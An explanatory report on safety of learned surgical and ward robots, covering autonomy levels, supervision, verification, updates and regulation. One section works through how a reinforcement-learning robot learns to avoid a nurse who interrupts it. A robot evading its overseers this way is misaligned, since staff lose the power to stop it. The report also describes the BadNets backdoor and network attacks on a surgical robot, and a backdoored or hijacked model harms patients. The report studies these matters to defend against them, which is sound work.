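Approving a plan gives the surgeon the most time to think, but the plan can't allow for a bleed that starts ten minutes later. Shared control keeps the surgeon involved throughout, which eliminates most of the labor savings expected from automation.

Published scales of autonomy combine the four functions into a single number. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to December 2023 and sorted the 49 surgical robots they found into five levels:

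| Level | Name | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4 | High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with little intervention | 0 |
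| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates without a person | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles for transplants. This count is almost three years old, but *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* still relied on its percentages in January 2026. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and the features helped with tasks such as moving the camera and taking measurements.

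Other researchers apply the levels differently. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at level 4. Lee and colleagues also count robots under the surgeon's continuous control as level 1, whereas *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* says most commercial systems are at level 0, which means no autonomy. A hospital would learn more by asking who performs each of the four functions than by asking for a robot's level.

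The level of autonomy is also a poor measure of risk because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, risk depends on the procedure. A level 3 robot that takes hair follicles from the scalp can do much less damage than a level 1 robot that a surgeon steers past the aorta.

### The time needed to intervene

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the robot then has to respond. The time available for all of this is roughly the robot's distance from the danger divided by its speed.

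The best measurements of takeover time come from automated driving rather than surgery. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take control from an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, though the averages for individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. They took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something else. A surgeon with both hands on the controls may respond faster than these drivers, but a nurse in the next room will be slower.

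If a person needs roughly 2.7 seconds to take control, a surgical instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second travels about 27 millimetres in that time. A ward robot at walking pace, about 1 metre per second, travels about 2.7 metres.

A surgeon who relies on an alarm has to wait for it before taking over. The wrist-camera detector described earlier took 0.98 seconds on average to raise an alarm, and adding the takeover time brings the total to about 3.7 seconds. If the instrument is 5 millimetres from a blood vessel when the fault begins, it must move no faster than about 1.4 millimetres per second (5 / 3.7) for the surgeon to stop it in time. The real limit would be lower, because half or more of takeovers may take longer than a typical time, and the instrument also needs time to stop.

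A surgical tool can be too close to an obstacle for a surgeon to react in time. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) defines a danger zone 7.5 millimetres wide around an obstacle and uses a nominal tool speed of 20 millimetres per second. At that speed, a tool heading straight for the obstacle would cross the zone in 0.375 seconds. People need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and a surgeon would also have to work out what was happening. A safety filter works in milliseconds, so it is much better suited to responding at this range.

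Designers can give the supervisor more time by making the robot slow down near delicate structures, warn earlier, or pause before any irreversible step. Pausing seems especially useful in surgery, where a badly placed clip can be moved but cutting the wrong duct causes serious injury. A robot could therefore wait for the surgeon's approval before each cut and need much less supervision in between.

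### Automation bias, alarm fatigue and loss of skill

A supervisor with enough time may still accept a mistake because the machine is usually right, a tendency called automation bias. Direct measurements from clinical robots are scarce, and the clearest medical evidence comes from reading images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

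Experience reduced the effect but didn't come close to removing it. These radiologists were also reading a still image, with no instrument moving towards an artery. Surgeons who approve a robot's plan are in a fairly similar position, so a hospital could test them the same way, by putting deliberate errors into some practice plans and counting how many the surgeons catch.

Alarm fatigue begins with the opposite problem, a machine that is wrong so often that staff start to ignore it. Drew and colleagues, in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), recorded the bedside monitors in five American intensive care units for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 alarms they checked that signalled abnormal heart rhythms, 89% were false. A ward robot's calls for help would compete with alarms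 like these for the same nurses' attention.

Clinicians can also lose skill when a machine does the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, and again no robot was involved.

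The problem could be worse in surgery. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 operations a year and a robot takes over the difficult part but hands it back in 5% of cases. The surgeon then does that part five times a year, mostly on patients whose anatomy was too unusual for the robot. Regularly operating by hand or practicing in a simulator would help, but a hospital would have to pay for the time.

### Gallbladder surgery with SRT-H

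The Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy (SRT-H) is a good example of a learned system built for supervision. Kim, Chen and colleagues trained it by imitation learning to perform part of a gallbladder removal on the da Vinci robot (*SRT-H*, 2025). Axel Krieger, who led the work at Johns Hopkins University, explained in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the robot finds the artery and the bile duct that lead to the gallbladder, puts three clips on each, and cuts between the clips. It doesn't free the gallbladder from the liver or take it out.

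The robot did one stage of the operation, and people loaded its clips and changed its tools. News coverage has exaggerated what it did. ZME Science, for example, wrongly headlined its article *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*.

SRT-H has two networks. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, explains how they work together:

1. Every three seconds, a planning network examines the five latest images from the endoscope.
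2. It predicts the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and whether the robot needs to correct a mistake.
3. If a correction is needed, it chooses one of 18 kinds of corrective movement and writes it as a short instruction.
4. A second network receives either the step or the correction, together with the camera images, and generates about two seconds of movement.

The training data came from pig organs outside the body. The project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives about 18,000 demonstrations, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives roughly 16,000. The researchers have since published *ImitateCholec*, a dataset for the same part of the operation, with more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 procedures. It includes good performances as well as recoveries, which ordinary demonstrations seldom include. To record the recoveries, the researchers deliberately put the robot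 in a bad position, such as with the gripper misaligned, and then demonstrated how to get out of it.

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that it had not seen in training. It completed all 17 steps on every one without anyone taking control. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In one recorded case, it aimed the clip applier at both tubes, and the planning network redirected it to one.

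The corrections matter because small error rates compound over a long procedure. If each of the 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time and failures could not be corrected, the robot would complete only about 84% of procedures (0.99¹⁷). To complete 99% of them, it would have to get each step right about 99.94% of the time.

The planning network was less reliable than the final result suggests. It predicted the next step with 97% accuracy and the need for a correction with 95%, but it chose the right kind of correction only 70% of the time. The robot could evidently try again after a poor correction. Trying again takes a few seconds with a loose gripper, but it might not be possible after a wrong movement with closed scissors.

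SRT-H was also about 41% slower than the one surgeon in the comparison, although it moved more smoothly. Krieger said that the researchers ran the robot slowly so that they could intervene, which was sensible. If a hospital later sped it up to fit in more operations, staff would have less time to intervene.

The surgeon is meant to watch the robot and, if necessary, stop it and finish by hand. People can also override the robot by voice or touchscreen. Speech is convenient for correcting a gripper that is in the wrong place, but it is slow. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "move the left gripper closer to me" takes almost three seconds to say. A surgeon who sees scissors closing on the wrong tube needs a pedal or a button to stop them quickly.

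Krieger hopes that the robot will help surgeons late in the day, when they are tired. This might well reduce manual errors. But a tired surgeon would then have to watch a robot that is nearly always right, and people find it hard to stay alert during such monitoring even when they are rested.

### What eight successes out of eight can show

The robot's eight successes in a row are strong evidence that it can do this task on different pig organs, because an unreliable system would be very unlikely to achieve them. They are much weaker evidence about how often the robot would fail.

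If the true success rate is p, the probability of eight successes in eight independent trials is p⁸. The 95% lower confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p⁸ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

The true success rate could therefore be as low as 69%, or almost one failure in every three procedures. A two-sided interval, which researchers also often report, has a lower limit of 63%. To show with the same confidence that the robot fails in fewer than 1% of procedures, the researchers would need 299 successes without a failure.

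Rare injuries are even harder to detect in a small number of operations. In *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024) describe bile duct injury as an uncommon but serious complication of gallbladder surgery. Suppose surgeons cause it in one operation in 500 and a robot causes it in one in 100. The robot would be five times as likely to cause the injury, but it would still have a 92% chance of completing eight operations without one (0.99⁸).

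The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the eight in the test, which used dead tissue. Dead tissue doesn't bleed or move with breathing. SRT-H did cope with blood-like red dye it hadn't seen in training, but dye doesn't keep flowing from a cut. The cameras on the robot's wrists are also too bulky for the small openings of keyhole surgery. Without them, the robot and any failure detector that relies on a wrist camera would lose part of their view.

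*SutureBot* (2025) notes that the tasks in SRT-H require less dexterity than suturing. Hu and colleagues include SRT-H among learned methods that often lack specific safety constraints, so it depends more on its supervisor than a robot with a no-go zone does. The SRT-H team is considering using uncertainty estimates to warn the surgeon when the robot's actions may be unreliable.

CUHK in Touch's *The Surgeon's Third Hand* (2025) reports that a robot from the Chinese University of Hong Kong pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in live animals. This is the university's own account, and it describes the robot's performance as consistently accurate, even in different lighting. A hospital couldn't estimate from a few successful manoeuvres how often a surgeon would have to step in.

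### Sharing force between a person and a robot

In the gallbladder tests, either the robot or the surgeon moved the instrument. The haptic study, published in October 2026, examined what happens when both push it at once ("haptic" refers to touch and force). The researchers add the two commands:

total force = human force + robot force

If the person pushes left with 0.03 newtons and the robot pushes right with 0.02, the net force on the tool is 0.01 newtons to the left. Each can push with up to 0.04 newtons in any one direction, about the weight of a four-gram object. Because the limits are equal, the robot can cancel the person's push completely. A surgical version should give the surgeon a higher limit or a way to disconnect the robot immediately, because otherwise the surgeon's involvement doesn't guarantee control.

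The task was simulated and involved no tissue. The tool had to follow a straight path, go around a rigid obstacle and return to the path. During training, a program took the person's place. In the "fixed" condition, the program acted like a spring and damper that pulled the tool along the path. In the "learned" condition, a second neural network learned the person's role while the robot learned its own.

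The researchers compared two methods based on penalties, called MADDPG and rMAPPO, with a constrained one. In the penalty methods, the robot loses points for approaching or touching the obstacle, so fast progress can make up for some danger. The constrained method, called the epigraph form, avoids this by keeping safety and performance apart. Training tries to reduce whichever of these is larger:

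max( predicted safety violation, predicted task cost − z )

Here, z is a budget for the task cost, which is high when the robot performs badly. A violation above zero means the tool comes within half a millimetre of the obstacle. If the predicted violation is 0.3 and the task cost is 0.1 over budget, training focuses on safety because the violation is the larger number. If the violation falls to −0.2, the excess cost is larger and training focuses on task performance. This method also avoids the multiplier used in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, which can grow without limit.

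In simulation, the constrained method was safer than rMAPPO but strayed further from the intended path. The researchers trained the policies with a learned partner and a sphere, then tested them with a cube, which none of them had seen. With rMAPPO, the tool was inside the cube 1.1% of the time and in the danger zone 5.1% of the time. With the constrained method, both figures were zero, but the tool stayed within a centimetre of the intended path only 3% of the time, compared with 30% for rMAPPO. An instrument that makes such wide detours could run into something else inside a patient.

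Two real people then took over the human role, using a hand-held device to move the simulated tool around the sphere. They completed 60 trials, ten for each version of the robot. "Forces opposed" is the share of time the two sides pushed against each other, counting only moments when both pushed noticeably.

| Robot's training method | Simulated partner in training | Reached the goal | Average time | Time in danger zone | Time in collision | Forces opposed |
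|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG (penalty) | Fixed | 100% | 9.2 s | 3.7% | 1.9% | 59% |
| MADDPG (penalty) | Learned | 90% | 13.1 s | 1.1% | 0% | 90% |
| rMAPPO (penalty) | Fixed | 100% | 10.4 s | 4.1% | 2.1% | 69% |
| rMAPPO (penalty) | Learned | 70% | 15.0 s | 3.7% | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| Epigraph (constrained) | Fixed | 100% | 9.1 s | 0.2% | 0% | 26% |
| Epigraph (constrained) | Learned | 100% | 11.1 s | 1.0% | 0% | 94% |

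The constrained robot that trained with the fixed partner did best on most measures. It was as fast as any other version and worked against the operator least. The success rate alone would be misleading, because a collision didn't end a trial. Both penalty-based robots with a fixed partner reached the goal every time, even though the tool spent about 2% of the time inside the obstacle.

Robots trained with a learned simulated human worked against real operators much more than robots trained with a simple spring, even though the learned partner was more flexible. With rMAPPO, the robot and the operator opposed each other almost constantly, and most of their effort cancelled out. This was probably because the two networks had adapted to each other in training and divided the work in a way no real operator knew.

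The evidence is still limited. The researchers tuned the link between the device and the simulator using movements from the same two operators, so the system already suited them. The device couldn't measure hand force, so the researchers calculated it from how far the simulated tool lagged behind the hand. The constrained robots had no collisions in 20 trials, but even if those trials were independent, the true share of trials with a collision could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The methods also differed in ways other than how they handled safety, so the constraint may not fully explain the results.

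### A person's power to stop the robot

*Risks of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applied to Fall Prevention Assist* also requires that people be able to interrupt the robot, as a measure against AI independence. Namba and Yamada's table calls for a "mechanism to stop braking with human interaction". Taken literally, this would keep the robot moving, but they presumably mean that a person who interacts with the robot must be able to stop it.

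The proposal to create this mechanism through the robot's training carries a risk of its own. A robot that earns a reward only for finishing its task loses that reward whenever someone stops it. Suppose it can reach a bed in five steps by passing a nurse who stops it half the time, or in ten steps by a route that avoids her. With the Nagoya discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the bed, the short route is worth 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.30, and the long route is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The robot therefore learns to avoid the nurse, although nobody intended this and it has no concept of being supervised.

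Designers can remove the incentive by leaving interrupted journeys out of the training data, which returns the value of the short route to 0.59. It would also be wise to keep the stop outside the network. A button or a contact strip around the base works whatever the policy has learned, and a confused patient who pushes the robot away can activate the strip without knowing what it is for. As with any emergency stop, the signal must put the robot in a safe state.

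### Who is responsible

Human oversight has a good case for being the main safeguard because a surgeon can stop a robot for reasons no engineer thought of, such as an odd color in the tissue or a remark from the anaesthetist. In the earlier experiments on chicken and beef, asking a person to finish the task doubled the robot's success rate, which is some evidence that human rescue works. However, the task was slow and the person only had to respond to a request, which is much easier than noticing an error the robot has not flagged.

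Regulators already rely on the surgeon for safety. Lee and colleagues report that the FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which emphasises that the surgeon is in control and responsible for safety. For robots at levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the automated actions and decides which the robot should carry out. Lee and colleagues think relying on the surgeon in this way may be an acceptable burden for current robots but may not be enough for more autonomous ones.

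The case against relying on human supervision is that the supervisor can end up with the blame and very little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator to the part of a car built to absorb a crash, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. A surgeon who had 0.375 seconds to stop a tool could not realistically have prevented the injury, even if she was listed as the supervisor on a hospital form.

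Responsibility should depend on what the supervisor could realistically have done. If a badly placed clip was in clear view for 20 seconds before the cut and the supervising surgeon was reading a message, she bears some of the responsibility. If the hospital had asked her to watch three operations at once, much of it shifts to the hospital. If the fault was invisible on her screen or too fast for anyone to stop, responsibility belongs with the people who chose the robot's speed, sensors and limits, even if she had a legal duty to supervise.

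Namba and Yamada recommend that developers specify which tasks belong to the robot and which to the staff, and check that every task is covered. For a supervised robot, this should include measuring how long a person needs to take over. If a manufacturer names the surgeon as the safeguard against a particular fault, it could create that fault in a simulator, without warning, and publish how many surgeons stopped the robot before it did harm.

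## Verification before use and after updates

A manufacturer that creates faults in a simulator can test only the faults it thinks of. Formal verification covers more because it proves mathematically that a network follows a stated rule for every input in a given range. For a small network, engineers can do this on an ordinary computer before the robot goes near a patient. The proof applies only to the network they checked, so an update that changes the weights requires a new proof.

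### Proof by interval bounds

Engineers first write a rule that sets a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. For example, if the laser measures less than 50 centimetres straight ahead, driving forward must not have the highest Q-value. A program called a verifier then calculates the lowest and highest values each output can take when the inputs are within those ranges.

The verifier works through the network one layer at a time. Suppose an input x is between 0 and 1, and a unit calculates 2x − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. Since 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, the unit's output is between 0 and 1. The verifier passes this interval to the next layer and continues until it has an interval for every network output.

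These intervals always contain the true values, but they are often too wide to prove the rule. Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1 and gives two scores, x for stopping and x − 0.2 for driving on. Stopping always scores 0.2 more, so the robot always stops. But the interval for stopping is 0 to 1, and the interval for driving on is −0.2 to 0.8. Because they overlap, the intervals alone don't rule out a score of 0.8 for driving on and 0 for stopping. This can't happen because both scores come from the same x, but the interval calculation ignores that connection.

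The usual remedy is to split the input range and check each piece. In a piece that starts at a and has width w, stopping scores at least a, and driving on scores at most a + w − 0.2. These bounds prove that stopping scores more if w is less than 0.2. Six equal pieces, each about 0.167 wide, are enough to prove this for the whole range, whereas with five, w is exactly 0.2 and the intervals still touch.

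Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Six pieces for each of 16 inputs make about 2.8 trillion combinations, and for the Nagoya robot's 196 inputs the number has 153 digits. Verifiers therefore split only the pieces where the proof fails. Many also use linear relaxation, which bounds each output with straight-line functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. In the example, the difference between the outputs is x − (x − 0.2) = 0.2 for any x, which proves their order without splitting.

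### Tissue retraction with and without penalties

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) applied interval bounds to a simulated kidney operation. The robot had to grasp the fat that covers the kidney and lift it to expose a tumour, moving in steps of half a millimetre. The researchers trained one policy with a penalty for touching an organ or leaving a safe workspace, and another without the penalty.

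They then checked both policies against 11 limits on the instrument's movement. The verifier split the inputs until it could classify each piece as safe or unsafe, then added up the sizes of the unsafe pieces. The violation rate is their share of the tested region. For example, if a policy broke a limit only when x was between 0.97 and 1, its violation rate would be 3%.

The mean violation rate was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it. The penalty barely reduced the share of the tumour that the policies exposed, which was 0.41 with it and 0.42 without. Neither share is impressive, since more than half of the tumour stayed hidden on average.

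The mean also doesn't show which limits the policy still violated. The penalised policy had no violations for nine of the 11 limits, but its violation rate was 24.4% for the limit on the spinal side, where a collision could be especially harmful. If that limit counted ten times as much as each other limit, the mean would rise from about 3% to almost 13%. Pore and colleagues suggest this kind of weighting. They also trained a policy with penalties for only three limits, including the spinal one. It had no violations on the spinal side but a rate of 100% for another limit, so a policy that learns the spinal limit can still be dangerous elsewhere.

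### Why a violation rate is not an accident rate

Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of breaking a limit. This is true if the robot is equally likely to be anywhere in the tested region, but a real robot visits some states far more often than others. The robot could enter the unsafe 3% in every operation if it lies on the usual route to the tumour, but may never break the limit if the unsafe states are in a corner that the instrument never reaches.

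*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives a bound that takes this into account, for a robot with a shield that takes over wherever the verifier has not certified the policy:

violation frequency ≤ ρ × d × μ

Here, μ is the certified share of all inputs, and ρ is the largest share of the certified region that may be unsafe. The factor d is how often the robot visits its most visited state, divided by how often it would visit that state if it visited all states equally. Suppose ρ is 3% and the whole region is certified, so μ is 1. If the robot visits all states equally, d is 1 and the bound is 3%. The bound rises to 30% when d is 10, and when d is 40 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

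In the kidney simulation, the violation rate probably overstates the danger. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the penalised policy rarely encountered the unsafe states. Many input combinations in the tested region are physically impossible, because the network's inputs include the instrument's position, the target's position and the distance between them. A sensor fault could still produce such a combination, and Pore and colleagues warn that these rare cases could be fatal.

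A violation is also a single wrong step of half a millimetre, which may do no harm. But an operation takes many steps. If each had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps would be about 95%. A 3% rate is therefore useful for comparing two policies on the same limits, but it does not guarantee that an operation will be safe. Even a rate of zero would cover only the limits that somebody specified, in a model that assumes the organs' positions are known.

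### What verification has achieved since

In a later study, some learned policies passed every check. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, trained policies to steer a camera capsule through a simulated colon. To keep verification manageable, they reduced each camera image to 16 brightness values. A bright edge usually means the wall is close, so they wrote four rules, each forbidding steering towards a bright edge.

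They verified 300 policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 300 trained with constrained reinforcement learning, which also limited contact with the wall. The table shows how many policies broke each rule.

| Bright edge | Ordinary policies | Constrained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 300 | 221 |
| Bottom | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that followed all four rules | 0 | 3 |

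Policies trained with either method reached the end of the colon 100% of the time, so that test alone would not have revealed any of these faults. In one ordinary policy, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 was enough to switch the robot from a safe movement to a dangerous one.

Only three of the 300 constrained policies (1%) passed verification. Selecting them by proof is sounder than picking the best three in a short simulation test, where some might have done well by luck, because a proof covers every input in the stated range. However, the four rules apply only when each brightness value is either at most 0.6 or at least 0.8, so an image with a value of 0.7 anywhere falls outside all of them. Corsi and colleagues also left fluids, polyps and movements of the colon for future work.

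Most verifiers check one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy can pass such checks at every step and still cause harm as small errors build up over time. A ward robot might never drive at a patient but still end up blocking the only way out of a room. To rule this out, the verifier also needs a model of how the surroundings respond. The possible states multiply with each step, and the verifier's bounds become wider.

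Finding all of a network's unsafe inputs can take a long time, even for single decisions. In one comparison in the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters, for a small aircraft collision-avoidance network. An approximate method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. For a simulated lunar lander, the approximate methods found only about three-quarters of the unsafe region. Developers can use a partial map to choose situations for further training, but a hospital shouldn't treat the unmapped part as safe.

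Verification is hardest for the kinds of network that recent robots use, and so far the policies with the strongest proofs are among the simplest. Networks with memory, which Namba and Yamada proposed for detecting change, respond to a whole history of inputs, so a verifier has to determine which histories could occur. Transformers, the type of network that the gallbladder robot SRT-H is named after, contain operations that do not fit the usual mathematics of verifiers. Marzari and colleagues list both as open problems.

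For larger networks, developers can search for failures in simulation. According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), this is more flexible and works on larger systems, but the conclusions depend heavily on how well the simulation represents real conditions. Developers can also check each action while the robot is working, as safety filters do. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, prefers this for vehicles because nobody can list every traffic situation in advance. The situations that arise on a busy ward are similarly hard to list.

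### Why an update voids earlier tests

Wards and patients change, and retraining on recent data can adapt a network to these changes. But training on a new ward can change what the robot does on an old one. Krasowski notes that every update to a policy requires new verification, even when engineers already have a complete set of rules and a model to check the policy against.

An update can improve a network's average results and still introduce new errors. Suppose a network misses 20 of 1,000 recorded dangers and its replacement misses only 12, but seven of those 12 are dangers that the old network caught. Nurses who have learned when to rely on the robot would have no warning of these new failures. Developers should therefore compare the two versions case by case and examine every new failure.

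A policy can also get worse during training before it improves. In the kidney study, the penalised policy had a mean violation rate of 39.3% about halfway through training, compared with 3.07% at the end. A developer who released an update too early could replace an adequate policy with a dangerous one.

An update may affect other safeguards too. Huang and colleagues set their failure detector's threshold using successful runs, and a new policy's successful runs may look different. The error bounds in Hu and colleagues' safety filter also depend on where the policy takes the instrument. But the safe region that Jäger and colleagues calculated for their fallback controller does not depend on the learned policy, so engineers can keep it as long as the robot itself stays the same. A robot with more safeguards that are independent of the policy is easier to update safely.

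### Frozen models, planned updates and learning in use

*Risks of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applied to Fall Prevention Assist* divides the life of an AI system into 12 parts. The first five run from concept to writing the software. Developers then train the network, adjust its settings, test it and try it in the field before putting it into service. The last two parts are disposal and managing all the others. An update takes the network back to training, so developers should repeat the testing and field trial before returning it to the ward.

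A hospital can handle change in three ways:

| Approach | Response to a changed ward | Evidence for the current network | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | None until someone replaces it | The original tests | The ward gradually stops resembling the test conditions |
| Planned updates | After weeks or months | New tests before each release | The tests miss a fault that the update introduced |
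| Learning in use | Immediate | Little or none | The robot learns something dangerous before anyone notices |

Freezing a model's weights keeps the original proofs about the network itself valid and lets engineers reproduce a fault months later. The robot can still become unsafe if the ward changes, in which case staff can restrict where it works until a new version is ready.

Letting a robot keep learning during clinical use is much harder to justify. If the Nagoya robot kept exploring on a ward, even at the lowest rate used in its training, it would make 360 random choices an hour. Even without random actions, its weights might differ by the afternoon from those engineers tested that morning.

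Planned updates seem the best compromise for most clinical robots. The developer can first run the new network beside the old one, without letting it control the robot, and count how often they disagree. This doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had made the new network's movements, so the next step should be a trial on one ward, with the old version ready to be restored. Updating every hospital at once would be risky, because any fault would appear in all of them. Companies that learn from a whole fleet, as Diligent Robotics does with Moxi, have particular reason to release updates gradually.

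### Tampering, hacking and misuse

An attacker can also modify the network. Namba and Yamada mention tampering with the AI model at the end of the robot's life, when a discarded machine may still contain its network and patients' data. While the robot is in service, a digital signature can protect the stored network because the robot can reject an altered file. The signature does not help if an attacker corrupted the training data before the developer signed the trained network.

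Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this kind of attack in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a network to recognise American traffic signs normally but to read a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit. The network did well on ordinary tests, which contained no stickers. Part of the fault survived when they retrained the network for another task. A hospital that adapts a network from an outside supplier could inherit such a fault without knowing it.

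Attackers can control a robot without tampering with its neural network. In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci and colleagues attacked the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery, through its network connection. They could alter the operator's commands, and they could also make the robot unusable by repeatedly triggering its automatic stop. An emergency stop is essential, but attackers can use false stops to disrupt an operation.

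Delivery robots have had similar weaknesses. In 2022 the security company Cynerio reported five vulnerabilities in the system that controls Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines and supplies in hospitals. An attacker could have driven the robots remotely or used their cameras. Aethon issued fixes, and Cynerio knew of no attack that had used the flaws. A speed limit inside the robot's motor controller would have reduced the possible harm, as long as the attacker could not change it over the network.

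Staff can misuse a robot without any technical skill, for example by taping over a sensor that keeps stopping it or by using a fall-prevention robot to keep a restless patient in bed. Education may help with the second case, but a taped-over sensor is often a sign that the robot stops too frequently. Designers can prevent the robot from moving when a sensor is covered, and should also fix the false alarms that led someone to cover it.

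### United States rules

The FDA allows manufacturers to plan updates in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan have three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again for each one.

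For a surgical robot, a plan might cover retraining the instrument-recognition network on images from a new camera and set a minimum detection rate that every version must reach. A plan for a robot that is to learn a new operation would be much harder to write, because the developer could not say in advance which tests would be enough. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that a device must remain safe and effective after the change, so following the plan is not enough. The guidance is not legally binding.

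The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), on managing AI devices throughout their life, is still a draft. In September 2026 the agency also published draft guidance on applications for surgical robots. It aims to complete both by the end of September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA paper would base the level of scrutiny on a device's clinical significance and autonomy. This is more sensible than relying on autonomy alone. The FDA paper also proposes assessing a device's competence somewhat as trainee doctors are assessed, with benchmark tests followed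 by clinical confirmation. It sets no requirements.

### European Union rules

In the European Union, the rules depend on what the robot does. Surgical and rehabilitation robots are medical devices under Regulation 2017/745. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer must also tell this body about substantial changes, which can require a new assessment.

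The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. These duties cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Like the American plans, the Act allows for learning after sale. Changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

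Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a surgical robot with a learned policy must still meet the medical device rules, but these contain little about neural networks.

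A robot that only carries linen or medicines is generally regulated as a machine, not a medical device. Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027, requires an independent assessment of machine-learning systems that change their own behavior and perform a safety function. This rule could cover a learned system that stops the robot in front of people, but it might not cover one that only chooses the quickest route. Manufacturers will therefore have a good reason to keep learned software out of the safety function.

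### Standards and the claim about IEC 61508

Standards specify technical details that laws leave open. IEC 80601-2-77 covers surgical robots and IEC 80601-2-78 covers rehabilitation robots. ISO 14971 sets out how to manage the risks of any medical device, including foreseeable misuse. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots that are not medical devices. It would be a natural starting point for a robot that helps people walk or stand.

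Japan has also produced more specific guidance. *Development of Safety Guideline of Robotic devices for Nursing care* (2025), from AMED, Japan's medical research agency, reports on three safety guides, for wearable transfer aids, other transfer aids and outdoor walking aids. The project team used records of accidents and near-misses to identify risks, and developed tests where needed. It based two draft national standards on existing standards for lifts and walking frames. Its draft for wearable aids had to wait because the revision of ISO 13482 was still under discussion in May 2025.

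The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, discourages AI for fault correction but does not prohibit it. Namba and Yamada overstated this in 2018 when they cited the edition and wrote that existing standards prohibit AI in safety technology. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which means safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It rates software techniques for four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. It lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at levels 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation at level 1. A developer who uses a technique that is not recommended has to justify it and agree it with the assessor.

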